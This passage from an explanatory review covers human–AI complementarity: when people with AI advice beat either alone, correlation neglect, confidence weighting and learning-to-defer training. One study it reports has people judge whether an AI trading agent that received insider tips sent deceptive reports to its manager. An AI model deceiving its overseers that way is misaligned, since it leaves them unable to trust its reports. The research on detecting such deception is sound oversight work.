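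Teams were right on 42.8% of these questions before seeing the AI answers and 81.7% afterwards. Their final score was slightly above the 77.6% they would have reached by picking the right AI answer whenever there was one. Explanations that showed a good understanding of the question were more likely to accompany correct answers. But teams tended to choose explanations that contained quotation marks or resembled the question's wording, although neither feature was a strong sign of correctness.

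Confidence scores did little to help teams choose between conflicting answers, because the systems used different scales. Teams were right about half the time in the 11 or so such decisions they based on confidence.

### When a machine confirms a mistake

When a team's first answer was wrong and good advice was available, the team failed to take it only 3.9% of the time. But when one AI teammate gave the same wrong answer as the team and the other gave the right one, teams failed to switch 64.5% of the time.

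| Gor and colleagues' teams, when their first answer was wrong | Cases | Failed to take correct help |
|---|---|---|
| An AI teammate gave the same wrong answer | 31 | 64.5% |
| No AI teammate gave the same answer | 967 | 2.0% |
| All cases | 998 | 3.9% |

The 64.5% failure rate is imprecise because it is based on only 31 cases, but those cases account for about half of all failures (20 of 39). Teams that had been confident in their first answer failed in 17 of 21 cases, while unsure teams failed in 3 of 10.

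A team that counts the AI's agreement as independent support shows correlation neglect. The team and the AI may have made the same mistake for the same reason, such as a clue that points towards a tempting wrong answer. Valuing agreement was reasonable in general, since when both AI teammates agreed and the team adopted their answer, it was nearly always right. But a team can't tell from agreement alone whether it comes from knowledge or from a shared error.

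Missing support could also make a team abandon a correct answer. Teams gave up a correct first answer in about eight of the 62 cases in which neither AI teammate backed it, but in only about three of 604 when at least one did. (The 998 and 666 cases behind these comparisons add up to more than the 1,440 decisions in the study's dataset, so the exact rates need some caution.)

Gor and colleagues did not control which answers the AI teammates gave. Questions on which a team and an AI system make the same mistake may be unusually deceptive, and teams might have stuck to their answers on those questions even without confirmation from the AI. An experiment could separate the effect of confirmation from the effect of deceptive questions by asking all teams the same questions and showing only some of them a confirming AI answer.

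### Which errors people catch without help

Shi and colleagues' October 2026 study of safety-related judgements is the largest recent comparison of people with and without AI help. It covers 35,613 judgements by 416 people on 3,957 items from eight datasets. The tasks included deciding whether an AI system's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and whether statements about different cultures were true. Unless stated otherwise, the human figures are for committees of three.

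Without assistance, the committees were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of items only the committee was right, and on 15.5% only Sonnet was. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would therefore have given 78.0% accuracy. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash in place of Sonnet, this would have been 76.6%.

On seven of the eight datasets, human committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although they were less accurate than Gemini overall.

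The errors people caught were often of a recognisable kind. On household tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, committees correctly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that the committees accepted. On reports by an AI trading agent that had received insider tips, Sonnet wrongly called 31 honest messages deceptive that the committees judged correctly, and the committees made the same mistake on two that Sonnet judged correctly. However, Sonnet caught four deceptive messages that the committees missed.

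Each question about culture listed several statements to mark as true or false, and the number Sonnet marked as true separated many of its errors from its correct answers. When Sonnet marked more than one as true, the committee was right in 96 of the 119 cases in which either Sonnet or the committee, but not both, was right. When Sonnet marked exactly one as true, the committee was right in 20 of 153 such cases. Sending the committee just the questions with several "true" answers would have produced 73 more correct answers than using Sonnet alone, a gain of about 6 percentage points on the 1,227 questions. A user could count the "true" answers without knowing anything about the model's internal workings. However, the researchers found the pattern after the fact, and it depends on 93% of the questions having exactly one true statement.

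### What changed with assistance

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of assistance. With *Top-N*, people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. The candidates appeared in random order without confidence scores, to discourage people from defaulting to the model's top-ranked answer. With *iterative subtask delegation*, Gemini divided the task into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest to the person.

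| Comparison | Humans right when the model was wrong | Humans right when the model was right | Human accuracy overall | Oracle choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, no assistance | 36.7% | 76% | 62.5% | 78.0% |
| Sonnet, Top-N | 20.6% | 84% | 61.7% | 72% |
| Gemini, no assistance | 36.2% | 78% | 62.5% | 76.6% |
| Gemini, subtask delegation | 21.8% | 89% | 64.5% | 71% |

(The figures without decimals follow from the paper's other results.)

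Overall human accuracy hardly changed, but committees with assistance corrected far fewer of the models' errors. They corrected about 280 of Sonnet's errors with Top-N, compared with about 500 without help. The correlation (phi) between the committees' errors and the model's rose from about 0.4 to 0.6 with Top-N and 0.7 with subtask delegation. Without assistance, the errors of Sonnet and Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, so the errors of assisted committees had become about as similar to the model's as another model's were.

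People had been particularly good at catching errors in detailed unsafe plans for the household robot, but their accuracy on these plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Top-N and to 84.9% with subtask delegation. Both methods helped a great deal on other tasks, raising accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is appropriate to treat groups of people differently.

These differences may not be causal, because the researchers could not confirm that they had assigned people at random. The comparison also uses the models' answers from a separate test, not the advice people saw. On two datasets, the tested models could search the web but the assistants could not. One of these was a set of factual questions on which human accuracy was 26.3 points lower with Top-N, so the advice may have been poor. Still, people corrected a smaller share of model errors with each method, including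 when the researchers looked at individual answers instead of committee votes.

Individual cases suggest how assistance might have led people to wrong answers. In one, the trading agent told its manager about the insider tips, so the reference answer was "not deceptive". All three people without assistance agreed. All three with Top-N chose "deceptive" after seeing a rationale that the message was meant to obscure the reason for the trade. Their average confidence was only 42%, compared with 67% for the people without assistance, so they apparently followed the suggestion despite doubts.

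Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. When Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong but another candidate on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception tasks, and 16% of the time on a task that asked which of two replies a user had preferred. Random guessing between two answers would be right about 50% of the time. People could not see which candidate was Sonnet's favourite, so the rationale for that answer may have been more convincing, although people may also have got some of these items wrong without any help.

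Subtask delegation was meant to let people supply what the model did not know. On the questions about culture, however, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

Assistance can also lead people to make errors that the model did not make. One question asked for a Danish film director born a certain number of years after two other people. Gemini's final answer was correct, but participants saw only its answers to the smaller questions. The three participants started from different facts and each chose a different wrong director, although one had seen the correct name along the way.

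### Why routing recovered so little

If people correct fewer errors after seeing the machine's answers, an alternative is to collect the human and machine answers separately and choose between them. Shi and colleagues tried this with 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal and human–machine pairing. They used the test results to pick the best rule for each combination, which favours this method, but it still scored on average 0.3 points below the human or machine alone, whichever was better.

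Some rules helped slightly. Accuracy across all test items rose from Sonnet's 67.0% to 67.9% when the choice between Sonnet and unassisted committees was based on how consistent each one's answers were. Always choosing the correct side when either was right would have reached about 79%.

The main difficulty was that confidence only partly separated right answers from wrong ones. Sonnet's stated confidence would be higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 73% of the time. The figure was 68% for Gemini and 64% for agreement within the human committee. Confidence is even less useful for finding errors that a model repeats consistently. On 39 items in the unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times and the committee was right. The rule never used the committee's answer on these items, because it kept the model's answer whenever confidence was tied.

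Routing also cannot restore a correct answer that the person has already given up. Sonnet's confidence on the insider-trading message was low enough for a router to send the case to a person. Someone who had not seen the suggestions would probably have corrected the error, but the three people who had seen them repeated it.

### Evidence without a verdict

One remedy is to help people check an answer without telling them what the machine concluded. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied people who verified factual claims in AI outputs. An AI assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its explanation, confidence and verdict. Their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence.

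People who see only the evidence have no verdict to copy and must reach a conclusion themselves. Consistent with this, teams in Gor and colleagues' study abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. However, the machine still chooses which evidence to show, and people can go wrong even without seeing a verdict, as the question about the Danish director shows. Search results also help little with judgements that no document settles, such as which of two replies someone would prefer.

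### A judgement before the advice

Another remedy is to ask people for their own answer before they see the machine's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that make people think before they accept advice, including one that asked for a decision first. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply adding explanations, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

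Telling people to look for themselves before they see the machine's marks may not be enough to stop them from copying its errors. The readers in Alberdi and colleagues' study had that instruction but did not have to record a decision before they saw the marks. Recording an answer first does not fully protect people either. Participants in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment did so and still accepted up to 34% of the wrong advice that contradicted their answers.

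The trivia teams also answered first, and they kept 98% of their correct answers. But at least one AI teammate agreed with most of those answers. When no AI teammate agreed with a correct answer, teams kept it about 87% of the time. Answering first may also make people defend a wrong answer, especially if a machine then agrees with them.

Shi and colleagues did not test either remedy, but they recommend testing both on cases where the model is confident but wrong. Routing by confidence tends to keep such cases away from people, so a person who does see the model's answer may be the last check. If people answer before seeing the machine's answer, an organisation can also keep their first and final answers and count how many correct ones they gave up after seeing the machine's.

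## When a human and a machine together beat the better of the two

A person who corrects some of a machine's errors usually also overrules some of its correct answers. If these mistakes outnumber the corrections, the pair does worse than the machine alone. Many experiments test only whether people do better with the machine than without it. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people can pass this test by accepting every answer from a more accurate machine, which raises the question of why a person should be involved. Complementarity is harder to achieve because the pair has to do better than both the person alone and the machine alone.

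When a human and a machine must choose between their two answers, they can do better together than the better of them alone only if each is right on some cases the other gets wrong, and they have some way to tell whom to believe on each case.

### Settling disagreements

In the 1,000-case example used to explain the overlap measures, the human is 85% accurate and the machine 90%. If the cases are yes-or-no questions, the two disagree on 190 of them. The machine is right on 120 of these and the human on 70, so always siding with the machine gives the right answer in 63% of the disagreements.

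The pair therefore beats the machine only if the person settles more than 63% of the disagreements correctly. The pair is 91.3% accurate if the person settles 70% correctly, but only 89.4% accurate at 60%, which is below the machine's 90% even though the person still settles most disagreements correctly.

Complementarity is harder to achieve with a more accurate machine. If the machine were 97% accurate and its errors were independent of the human's, it would be right in 85% of their disagreements. A person who settled 70% of disagreements correctly would have improved on the old machine's accuracy but would do worse than the new machine alone. Shi and colleagues tried settling disagreements by confidence, using models from 2026, and the results were on average slightly worse than those of the better of the two alone.

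### Voting, weighting and averaging

Two voters cannot settle a disagreement by majority. If the pair in the example settled disagreements by tossing a coin, they would be right 87.5% of the time, midway between their accuracies. With three voters who are each 90% accurate and err independently, a majority vote is right 97.2% of the time. But if two of the three are machines that always give the same answer, they outvote the human in every disagreement and the accuracy stays at 90%. Language models often share errors, so adding more of them to a vote may let them outvote the human without adding much information.

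When a human and a machine disagree and their answers are weighted by confidence, the more confident answer wins. Suppose that "yes" and "no" are initially equally likely, the human is 70% sure of "yes", and the machine is 90% sure of "no". The human's odds are 7 to 3 for "yes" and the machine's are 9 to 1 for "no", which combine to 27 to 7 for "no", or 79%. If both had favoured "no" with these confidences, the combined odds would be 21 to 1, or 95%. These calculations are valid only if each one's stated confidence matches how often it is right and the two have independent evidence.

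Averaging two numerical estimates can be more accurate than either one, even in a single case. If a house is worth £300,000, and a valuer estimates £290,000 and a program estimates £310,000, the average is exactly right. Neither estimate was correct, so the pair gained without meeting the first requirement.

### The best weights for two estimates

Suppose that the valuer and the program are both unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero over many houses. The valuer's errors have standard deviation σ_V, the program's have σ_P, and the correlation between them is r. The weight on the program that minimises the variance of the combined error is

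w = (σ_V² − r·σ_V·σ_P) / (σ_V² + σ_P² − 2r·σ_V·σ_P)

and the valuer gets the remaining 1 − w. The resulting variance is

σ_V²·σ_P²·(1 − r²) / (σ_V² + σ_P² − 2r·σ_V·σ_P)

In a hypothetical example, the valuer's errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the program's errors have a standard deviation of 2, in units of £10,000. If the errors were independent, the best weight on the program would be 20%, which would reduce the variance from 1 for the valuer alone to 0.80.

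| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the program | Variance with the best weight | Variance with 20% weight | Variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 12.5% | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.75 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the program should get no weight. When the valuer is £10,000 too high, the program is also £10,000 too high on average, so its estimate is in effect the valuer's estimate with added noise. Someone who assumes the errors are independent still gives the program 20% of the weight, which raises the variance from 1 to 1.12, but believes they have lowered it to 0.80.

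In general, the less accurate estimate should get positive weight only if the correlation is below the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, here 0.5. Above that point the best weight is negative. At a correlation of 0.8, the program's errors tend to be larger versions of the valuer's, and moving the valuer's estimate away from the program's would reduce the variance to 0.80. Few people would know the correlation precisely enough to try this.

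Weighting the two equally increases the variance throughout this example because the program is so much worse than the valuer. If they were equally accurate, a plain average would have a variance of (1 + r)/2, or 0.75 at a correlation of 0.5. Correlated errors therefore do much less harm when the two are similarly accurate.

### Correlation neglect

Someone who gives the program a 20% weight regardless of the correlation shows *correlation neglect*, treating two sources as independent when their errors are related. In yes-or-no decisions, this mistake makes agreement between the two look more convincing than it is.

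*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses a medical example to show how large the mistake can be. One person in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and a machine each flag 70% of those who have it and 1% of those who don't. A single flag means a 6.5% chance of disease, because healthy people are so much more common. If the doctor and the machine use independent evidence, two flags raise the chance to 83.1%. But if both rely on the same test and flag exactly the same people, the machine's flag adds nothing and the chance remains 6.5%.

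Amin and colleagues express the effect of machine advice, for squared error and some similar measures, as

improvement = value of the machine's new information − cost of misusing its advice

In the house example, the program's new information is worth 0 and the loss from misuse is 0.12. Someone who knew the correlation and used the best weights would never do worse after seeing the program's estimate, so the whole loss comes from misuse.

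The framework treats both sources as averages of many small pieces of evidence. Overlap is the share of the machine's evidence that the human already has. In the house example, the overlap is 100%, as if the program had used a quarter of the valuer's evidence and nothing else.

Amin and colleagues then consider a person who knows how accurate each source is but ignores the overlap. If the overlap is below 50%, the machine's advice always helps. Above 50%, a weak machine makes the person's judgment worse, and only a strong enough one helps. The following figures come from their formulas and assume that the person's own evidence is as informative as what everyone knew beforehand. They express the machine's information as a multiple of the person's, where information is 1 divided by the variance of the error.

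| Overlap | Person does best alone | Person with advice does best | Machine does best alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | Up to 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| 67% | Below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| 85% | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

Complementarity occurs only in the middle column, and more overlap makes that range narrower until it disappears.

Amin and colleagues conclude that a machine that keeps improving will eventually do better alone than with a person, unless people learn to use it better. This conclusion depends on people continuing to ignore the overlap and on the overlap staying roughly constant as machines improve. Amin and colleagues derive the second condition by assuming that better machines draw more evidence at random from a fixed pool. A new sensor or kind of record could change the overlap. The model is theoretical, and they recommend measuring overlap in fields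 such as medicine.

Real people also make other mistakes, and some may partly offset correlation neglect. At a correlation of 0.25, for example, the program's advice should get 12.5% of the weight, but a person who ignores the correlation gives it 20%. If that person also tends to give advice too little weight, they might end up closer to 12.5% by accident.

### When accuracy varies between kinds of case

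Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, examined when complementarity is possible if accuracy depends on the kind of case. They assume that the pair's average error on each kind of case lies between the human's and the machine's. Complementarity is then impossible if one is at least as good as the other on every kind of case. It is also impossible if neither's accuracy varies between kinds of case, or if the person gives the machine the same weight on all of them.

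In one example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. They are wrong by 0.75 grades on average, and an algorithm is wrong by 0.50. There are two equally common kinds of patient, and doctors give their own judgement 25% weight for one kind and 75% for the other.

| | Doctor's error | Algorithm's error | Weight on the doctor | Error together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Smaller differences** | | | | |
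| Patients the algorithm grades better | 1.00 | 0.35 | 25% | 0.51 |
| Patients the doctor grades better | 0.50 | 0.65 | 75% | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.53 |
| **Larger differences** | | | | |
| Patients the algorithm grades better | 1.15 | 0.20 | 25% | 0.44 |
| Patients the doctor grades better | 0.35 | 0.80 | 75% | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.45 |

The average errors and the weights are the same in both halves of the table. Doctors rely on the right partner in both halves, but they beat the algorithm only where they and the algorithm differ more in which patients they grade well.

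When the algorithm is the more accurate partner overall, Donahue and colleagues' condition for complementarity is

(H − A) × average weight on the human < Cov(weight on the human, a − h)

Here H and A are the average errors of the human and the algorithm, and h and a are their errors on a given kind of case. The left side is the error added by giving any weight to the less accurate partner, and the right side is the error removed by giving that weight on the right kinds of case. The added error is 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125, in both halves of the table. With smaller differences, the reduction is 0.10, so the pair's average error is 0.025 higher than the algorithm's. With larger differences, the reduction is 0.175, so the pair's average error is 0.05 lower.

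A human and an algorithm can do better together than either alone even when both find the same cases hard. In another example from Donahue and colleagues, doctors are wrong by 1.48 grades on hard patients and 0.02 on easy ones, while the algorithm is wrong by 0.53 and 0.47. With the same weights, the pair's error is again 0.45 grades.

Not every patient gains from such a pair. In the table with larger differences, the patients whom doctors grade better than the algorithm does had an average error of 0.35 without the algorithm and 0.46 with it. Donahue and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, complementarity always leaves at least one kind of case no better off than with the human alone. In their introduction, they also claim that at least one group does worse, but that does not follow, because a pair that always relied on the better partner would keep those patients' average error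 at 0.35. If the kinds of case correspond to groups of people, an improvement on average may make results worse for one group.

The impossibility results assume that the pair's error always lies between the human's error and the machine's. This assumption suits a pair that chooses between two answers, but it rules out much of the benefit of averaging them. If two equally accurate valuers make independent errors, averaging their estimates halves the error variance, even if neither is better on any kind of house and the weights never change. The impossibility results therefore do not apply to them.

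### How much correlation and unequal accuracy matter in practice

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022), 145 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image networks, retrained to different degrees on distorted photographs, classified the same 4,800 photographs. A statistical model then combined the answers and confidence of two people, two networks, or one of each.

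The model estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. A person and a network therefore had more independent information to combine than two people or two networks. These correlations describe the underlying support for each category, so they are not comparable with phi or kappa for right and wrong answers.

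Steyvers and colleagues count a mixed pair as complementary if it beats both a pair of people and a pair of networks. This test differs from beating the better partner alone, and it helps decide whether a person or a network should give the second opinion. The better choice was sometimes a less accurate partner of the other kind. A network that was less accurate than people could help a person more than a second person could, and a person could help a network more than another network that was more accurate than people.

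But across 320 comparisons, this held only when people and networks were similarly accurate, within a fairly narrow band. The paper's formula has the same structure as the variance formula for two estimates. With the correlations the researchers estimated, it implies that a mixed pair beats two networks only if the person's information is at least 72% as strong as a network's, where strength means how far the right category stands out from the noise. If people's and networks' information were uncorrelated, 41% would be enough. Lower correlation therefore lets mixed pairs win across a larger accuracy gap, but there is still a limit.

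The researchers also tested how much confidence helped the mixed pairs:

| Information used by the statistical model | Accuracy, least distorted pictures | Accuracy, most distorted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 89.5% | 63.6% |
| Answers and human confidence | 90.3% | 68.6% |
| Answers and network confidence | 92.5% | 70.7% |
| Answers and both kinds of confidence | 92.7% | 72.2% |

Correcting for the mistakes each partner tends to make in particular categories raised the last row to 93.3% and 74.8%. On the hardest pictures, even a confidence rating of low, medium or high from the person added 5 points when the network gave no confidence rating, and 1.5 points when it did.

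These networks, such as AlexNet, are now old, so the accuracies are a poor guide to current systems. The method also kept people from copying the networks' errors, a problem in most workplaces, because they never saw the networks' answers. A statistical model trained on pictures with known labels made the final choice.

### Confidence that separates right from wrong

In *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity Improves AI-assisted Decision Making*, Li and Steyvers (2025) tested whether people can use a machine's confidence themselves. They measured metacognitive sensitivity, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is useless and 100% is perfect.

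Calibration is how closely a machine's stated confidence matches its share of right answers. A machine that is right 66% of the time and always states 66% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a person decide which answers to reject.

The 110 participants watched coloured dots move down a screen for three seconds and judged which of four colours was the most common. They gave an answer, saw the answer and confidence of a simulated machine, and could then change their own. After each of 100 rounds they learned the right answer. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five machines:

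| Machine's accuracy | How well its confidence separated right from wrong | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 76% | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 89% | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 99% | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 99% | 57% | 78% |

People's final accuracy ranged from 67% to 78% across four equally accurate machines. People did about as well with the machine whose confidence was uninformative as they would have by accepting all its answers. They made better decisions with the machine that was right only 55% of the time than with three of the more accurate machines, and all three differences were statistically significant.

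An ideal decision maker would follow the machine whenever its answer was more likely to be right than their own. The machine was right 66% of the time. If people could tell exactly when it was wrong, and their own errors were independent of its errors, they would get 53% of the remaining 34% right, for a total of about 84%. Participants with the best-informed version reached 78%, so they used most, but not all, of the available information.

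Few real machines have confidence this informative. The machine at 76% in the table is closest to the models in Shi and colleagues' study, and people who used it were only 3 points more accurate than the machine alone. That gain is uncertain, because only about 22 people used each machine and the standard error of their average accuracy was about 2 points.

The experiment also gave people unusually good conditions for learning. They repeated one task 100 times with immediate feedback, so they could find out what a given level of confidence meant.

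### Average results and successful combinations

The broadest evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of more than 100 studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. According to a summary in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026), people with AI often did better than people alone but did not, on average, beat the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination was significantly worse than the better partner in prediction tasks, but the average effect was positive in creative tasks, such as producing pictures or text.

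The negative average is consistent with what happens when the person and the machine disagree. If the machine is clearly better, a person who cannot tell which of its answers to reject will lose accuracy by overriding it. Creative work may be different because people can keep one paragraph of a draft and rewrite another, instead of choosing between two finished answers. The result can be better than either partner's version, much as the average of two estimates can be more accurate than either one.

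Ferrario and colleagues also note that showing explanations or confidence did not reliably produce complementarity. This is compatible with Li and Steyvers's results, because showing confidence can help only if the confidence is informative and people understand it.

An average across studies does not rule out success under the right conditions. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* tested teams on BrainBench, where the task is to tell the original summary of a neuroscience study from a version with altered results. It compared all 15 teams that could be formed from a human and three language models. The models were slightly more accurate than people, but people and models made errors on different items, and both tended to be more confident when they were right. The paper concludes that these two conditions make human–model teams reliable.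 Zöller and colleagues (2025) also reported success in combining diagnoses by people and language models, and examined how the two groups' errors differed.

Like Steyvers and colleagues' image experiment, these studies used a fixed rule to combine separate judgements. In most experiments on advice, people see the machine's answer and then make the decision themselves, which can make their errors more like the machine's. The successes therefore do not show that a doctor who reads a model's diagnosis would do equally well.

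People who see the AI answers can sometimes succeed too, as Gor and colleagues' trivia teams did. Those teams had more help in judging answers than most users of a single system, because they could compare two AI answers, check explanations and draw on considerable experience of trivia.

### A result known only afterwards

Ferrario and colleagues describe several objections to using complementarity as the standard for human–machine teams. It is a yes-or-no result, so a team passes whether it beats the better partner by 0.1 points or by 10. It is also relative to the partners' own performance, so two poor decision makers can achieve it and still perform poorly together, while nobody can achieve it with a machine that never errs. Researchers can establish it only once they know the right answers, so doctors cannot use it to decide whom to believe about a current patient.

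They reply that complementarity should count as evidence about a way of working. If a clinic's doctors using diagnostic software have repeatedly been more accurate than either the doctors or the software alone, a patient has a reason to trust the next joint diagnosis before anyone knows whether it is right. Philosophers call this account reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives good results. Complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for such reliability. Patients would also want to know whether the clinic had tested the software on similar people, trained its staff and monitored the effects of updates.

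This reply answers the timing objection for patients, managers and regulators, who have to decide whether to trust the whole process. It helps the doctor less, because a good record does not show whether the doctor or the software is right in a particular disagreement. The doctor still needs informative confidence or some other sign. The record also becomes less useful when an update changes which cases the software gets wrong, as Ferrario and colleagues acknowledge.

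To replace the yes-or-no result, they propose measuring the size of the gain and subtracting its cost:

net gain = (error of the better partner − error of the team) − λ × cost

λ converts the cost, such as staff time, into the same units as the error. Suppose a team makes 30 fewer errors per 1,000 cases than the machine alone. If the person spends five minutes on each of 100 selected cases, preventing an error takes about 17 minutes. If they have to check all 1,000, it takes 167 minutes. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an error costs, and a hospital and an online shop would reasonably set different values of λ.

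Another approach is to control the outcome during the work. In Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues' *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026), the person proposes a set of possible answers, the machine responds with its own set, and they can repeat this over several rounds. The user sets limits in advance on how often the machine may drop a right answer the person proposed and how often it may fail to add one the person missed. After each problem, the system receives the right answer and adjusts how readily it includes answers in its sets.

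Noorani and colleagues report that the method kept both kinds of failure within the chosen limits, in simulated medical diagnosis and in a study of people solving picture puzzles. Tightening or loosening the limits also changed people's accuracy in predictable ways. Keeping to the limits does not guarantee that the pair will beat the better partner, because the machine's set may include several wrong answers alongside the right one, and the person may pick a wrong one. The method also requires the right answer after each problem, which is easy to get for a puzzle but may take months in a clinic.

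## Training machines to be right where people are wrong

Developers usually train a machine to make as few errors as possible on its own. When it shares the work with a person, however, its errors matter only on the cases it ends up deciding. In a constructed example, there are two equally common kinds of case, A and B. The human errs on 5% of A and 30% of B, and a developer can choose between two models:

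| | Errs on A | Errs on B | Error rate alone | Error rate if the human decides A and the model decides B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Model 2 | 25% | 4% | 14.5% | 4.5% |

Model 2 performs worse alone, but the team does better with it. Its many errors on A don't affect the team's results, because the human decides those cases.

This advantage depends on sorting the cases correctly. If a fifth of each kind goes to the wrong decider, the team errs on 9.1% of cases with model 2 and 10% with model 1. If more than about 24% goes to the wrong decider, using model 1 alone for every case is best.

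### The deferral objective

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed training a model together with the rule that decides which cases go to the human. They called this *learning to defer*. It minimises the loss of the whole team:

team loss = average of [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × human's loss]

Here s is 1 if the case goes to the human and 0 if the model decides it. An older method, *rejection learning*, replaces the human's loss with a fixed penalty for every case sent to the human. The model then sends the cases where its predictions are least certain, which makes sense only if the human is equally accurate on all cases. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment, working with a doctor who is even worse at it. Rejection learning would send these cases to the doctor, while learning to defer would leave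 them with the model.

Training requires past cases with both the right answer and the human's answer. For each case, it goes through these steps:

1. The network produces a probability for the answer and a second number, π, which is the probability of sending the case to the human.
2. The program draws s at random, with probability π of getting a 1.
3. It calculates the model's loss if s is 0 and the human's loss if s is 1.
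4. It adjusts the network to reduce that loss. A random draw has no slope to follow, so the program uses a smooth approximation of it.

Once the model is in use, a case goes to the human if π is above 0.5. Training raises π for cases where the human does better than the model. The model's errors on those cases then count for less, so training concentrates on the remaining cases.

Madras and colleagues tested the method on predictions of reoffending and of patients' other illnesses. They simulated the human decision makers with classifiers that had extra information. In one test, they reversed 30% of the simulated humans' predictions for some groups, such as younger defendants. The deferring models sent the simulated humans more cases from the groups that those humans judged reliably, and the best combinations were more accurate than either partner alone. In the reoffending task, however,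 the extra information included part of the answer, because it showed whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend violently. The results therefore show that the method can find a pattern of strengths and weaknesses where one exists, but they don't show that real judges have such a pattern.

### Deferral as an extra answer

A network is hard to train directly on its number of right and wrong answers, because a small adjustment usually leaves the count unchanged. Researchers train on a smoother substitute, but an unsuitable one can teach the network the wrong rule. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, adapted Madras and colleagues' loss to small pictures in ten categories, and the network never deferred to the simulated human. As the network learned its training pictures, its loss on them fell to zero while the human's loss stayed the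 same, so training favored keeping every picture.

Mozannar and Sontag's own loss treats "defer" as one more possible answer. A network for ten categories gets an eleventh output, and the eleven outputs add up to 1:

loss = −log p(right answer) − [human right] × log p(defer)

The bracket is 1 if the human got the training case right and 0 otherwise. A high probability for the right answer always reduces the loss. A high probability for deferral also reduces it, but only when the human was right, and because the two probabilities share the same total, raising one leaves less for the other.

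With enough data, a flexible enough network trained with this loss defers exactly when the human is more likely to be right than the network's best answer. Suppose that 80% of pictures of a certain kind show a cat and 20% show a dog, and that people identify 90% of them correctly. The ideal outputs for cat, dog and "defer" are in the ratio 80 to 20 to 90, or 42%, 11% and 47%, so the network defers.

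Mozannar and Sontag also show that an ideal network trained for the team would give the same answers as one trained to work alone, because it would not have to do worse on A to do better on B. The choice between models 1 and 2 arises only because real networks have limited size and data. Training for the team should therefore help most when a model cannot be good at everything.

For such cases, Mozannar and Sontag added an adjustable weight to training cases that the human gets right. With a weight of 0, the network is not trained to answer those cases. They tested this in 200 simulated tasks with a simple linear model that usually could not fit both groups of cases. A weight of 0 made the team 6.4 points more accurate (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 9.1) than training the model by itself and then comparing its confidence with the human's expected accuracy. Weights of 0.5 and 1 gave no advantage.

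*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that even if a limited network could form an errorless team with the human, minimising this loss or several later versions of it is not guaranteed to find that team. Some newer losses do have this guarantee.

### What training for the team has gained

*Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020) tested the idea with real human answers from two tasks. In one, volunteers had sorted pictures of galaxies into five classes. In the other, pathologists under time pressure had looked for cancer in 127 slides of lymph-node tissue. The researchers compared two ways of building a team. They either trained the model for accuracy and then added a rule for when to consult the human, or trained the model and the rule together. They measured loss as classification errors plus a penalty for consulting the human.

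In one family of methods, joint training reduced the loss on galaxies by an average of 39% with the simplest model and about 9% with larger ones. On the slides, the average reductions were about 5% and less than 2%, respectively. More capable models gained less, which is consistent with the theory. Joint training helped more when a missed cancer counted twice as much as a false alarm, because training then had to prioritize avoiding some errors over others.

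Joint training also changed which slides the model got wrong. A tenth of the slides accounted for more than 68% of the pathologists' errors. The separately trained model was wrong on 29% of these slides and the jointly trained model on none, but the jointly trained model made more errors on slides that pathologists almost always got right. The total loss fell by only 2%. A tenth of the 127 slides is about 13, so the improvement on the hard ones amounts to about four slides.

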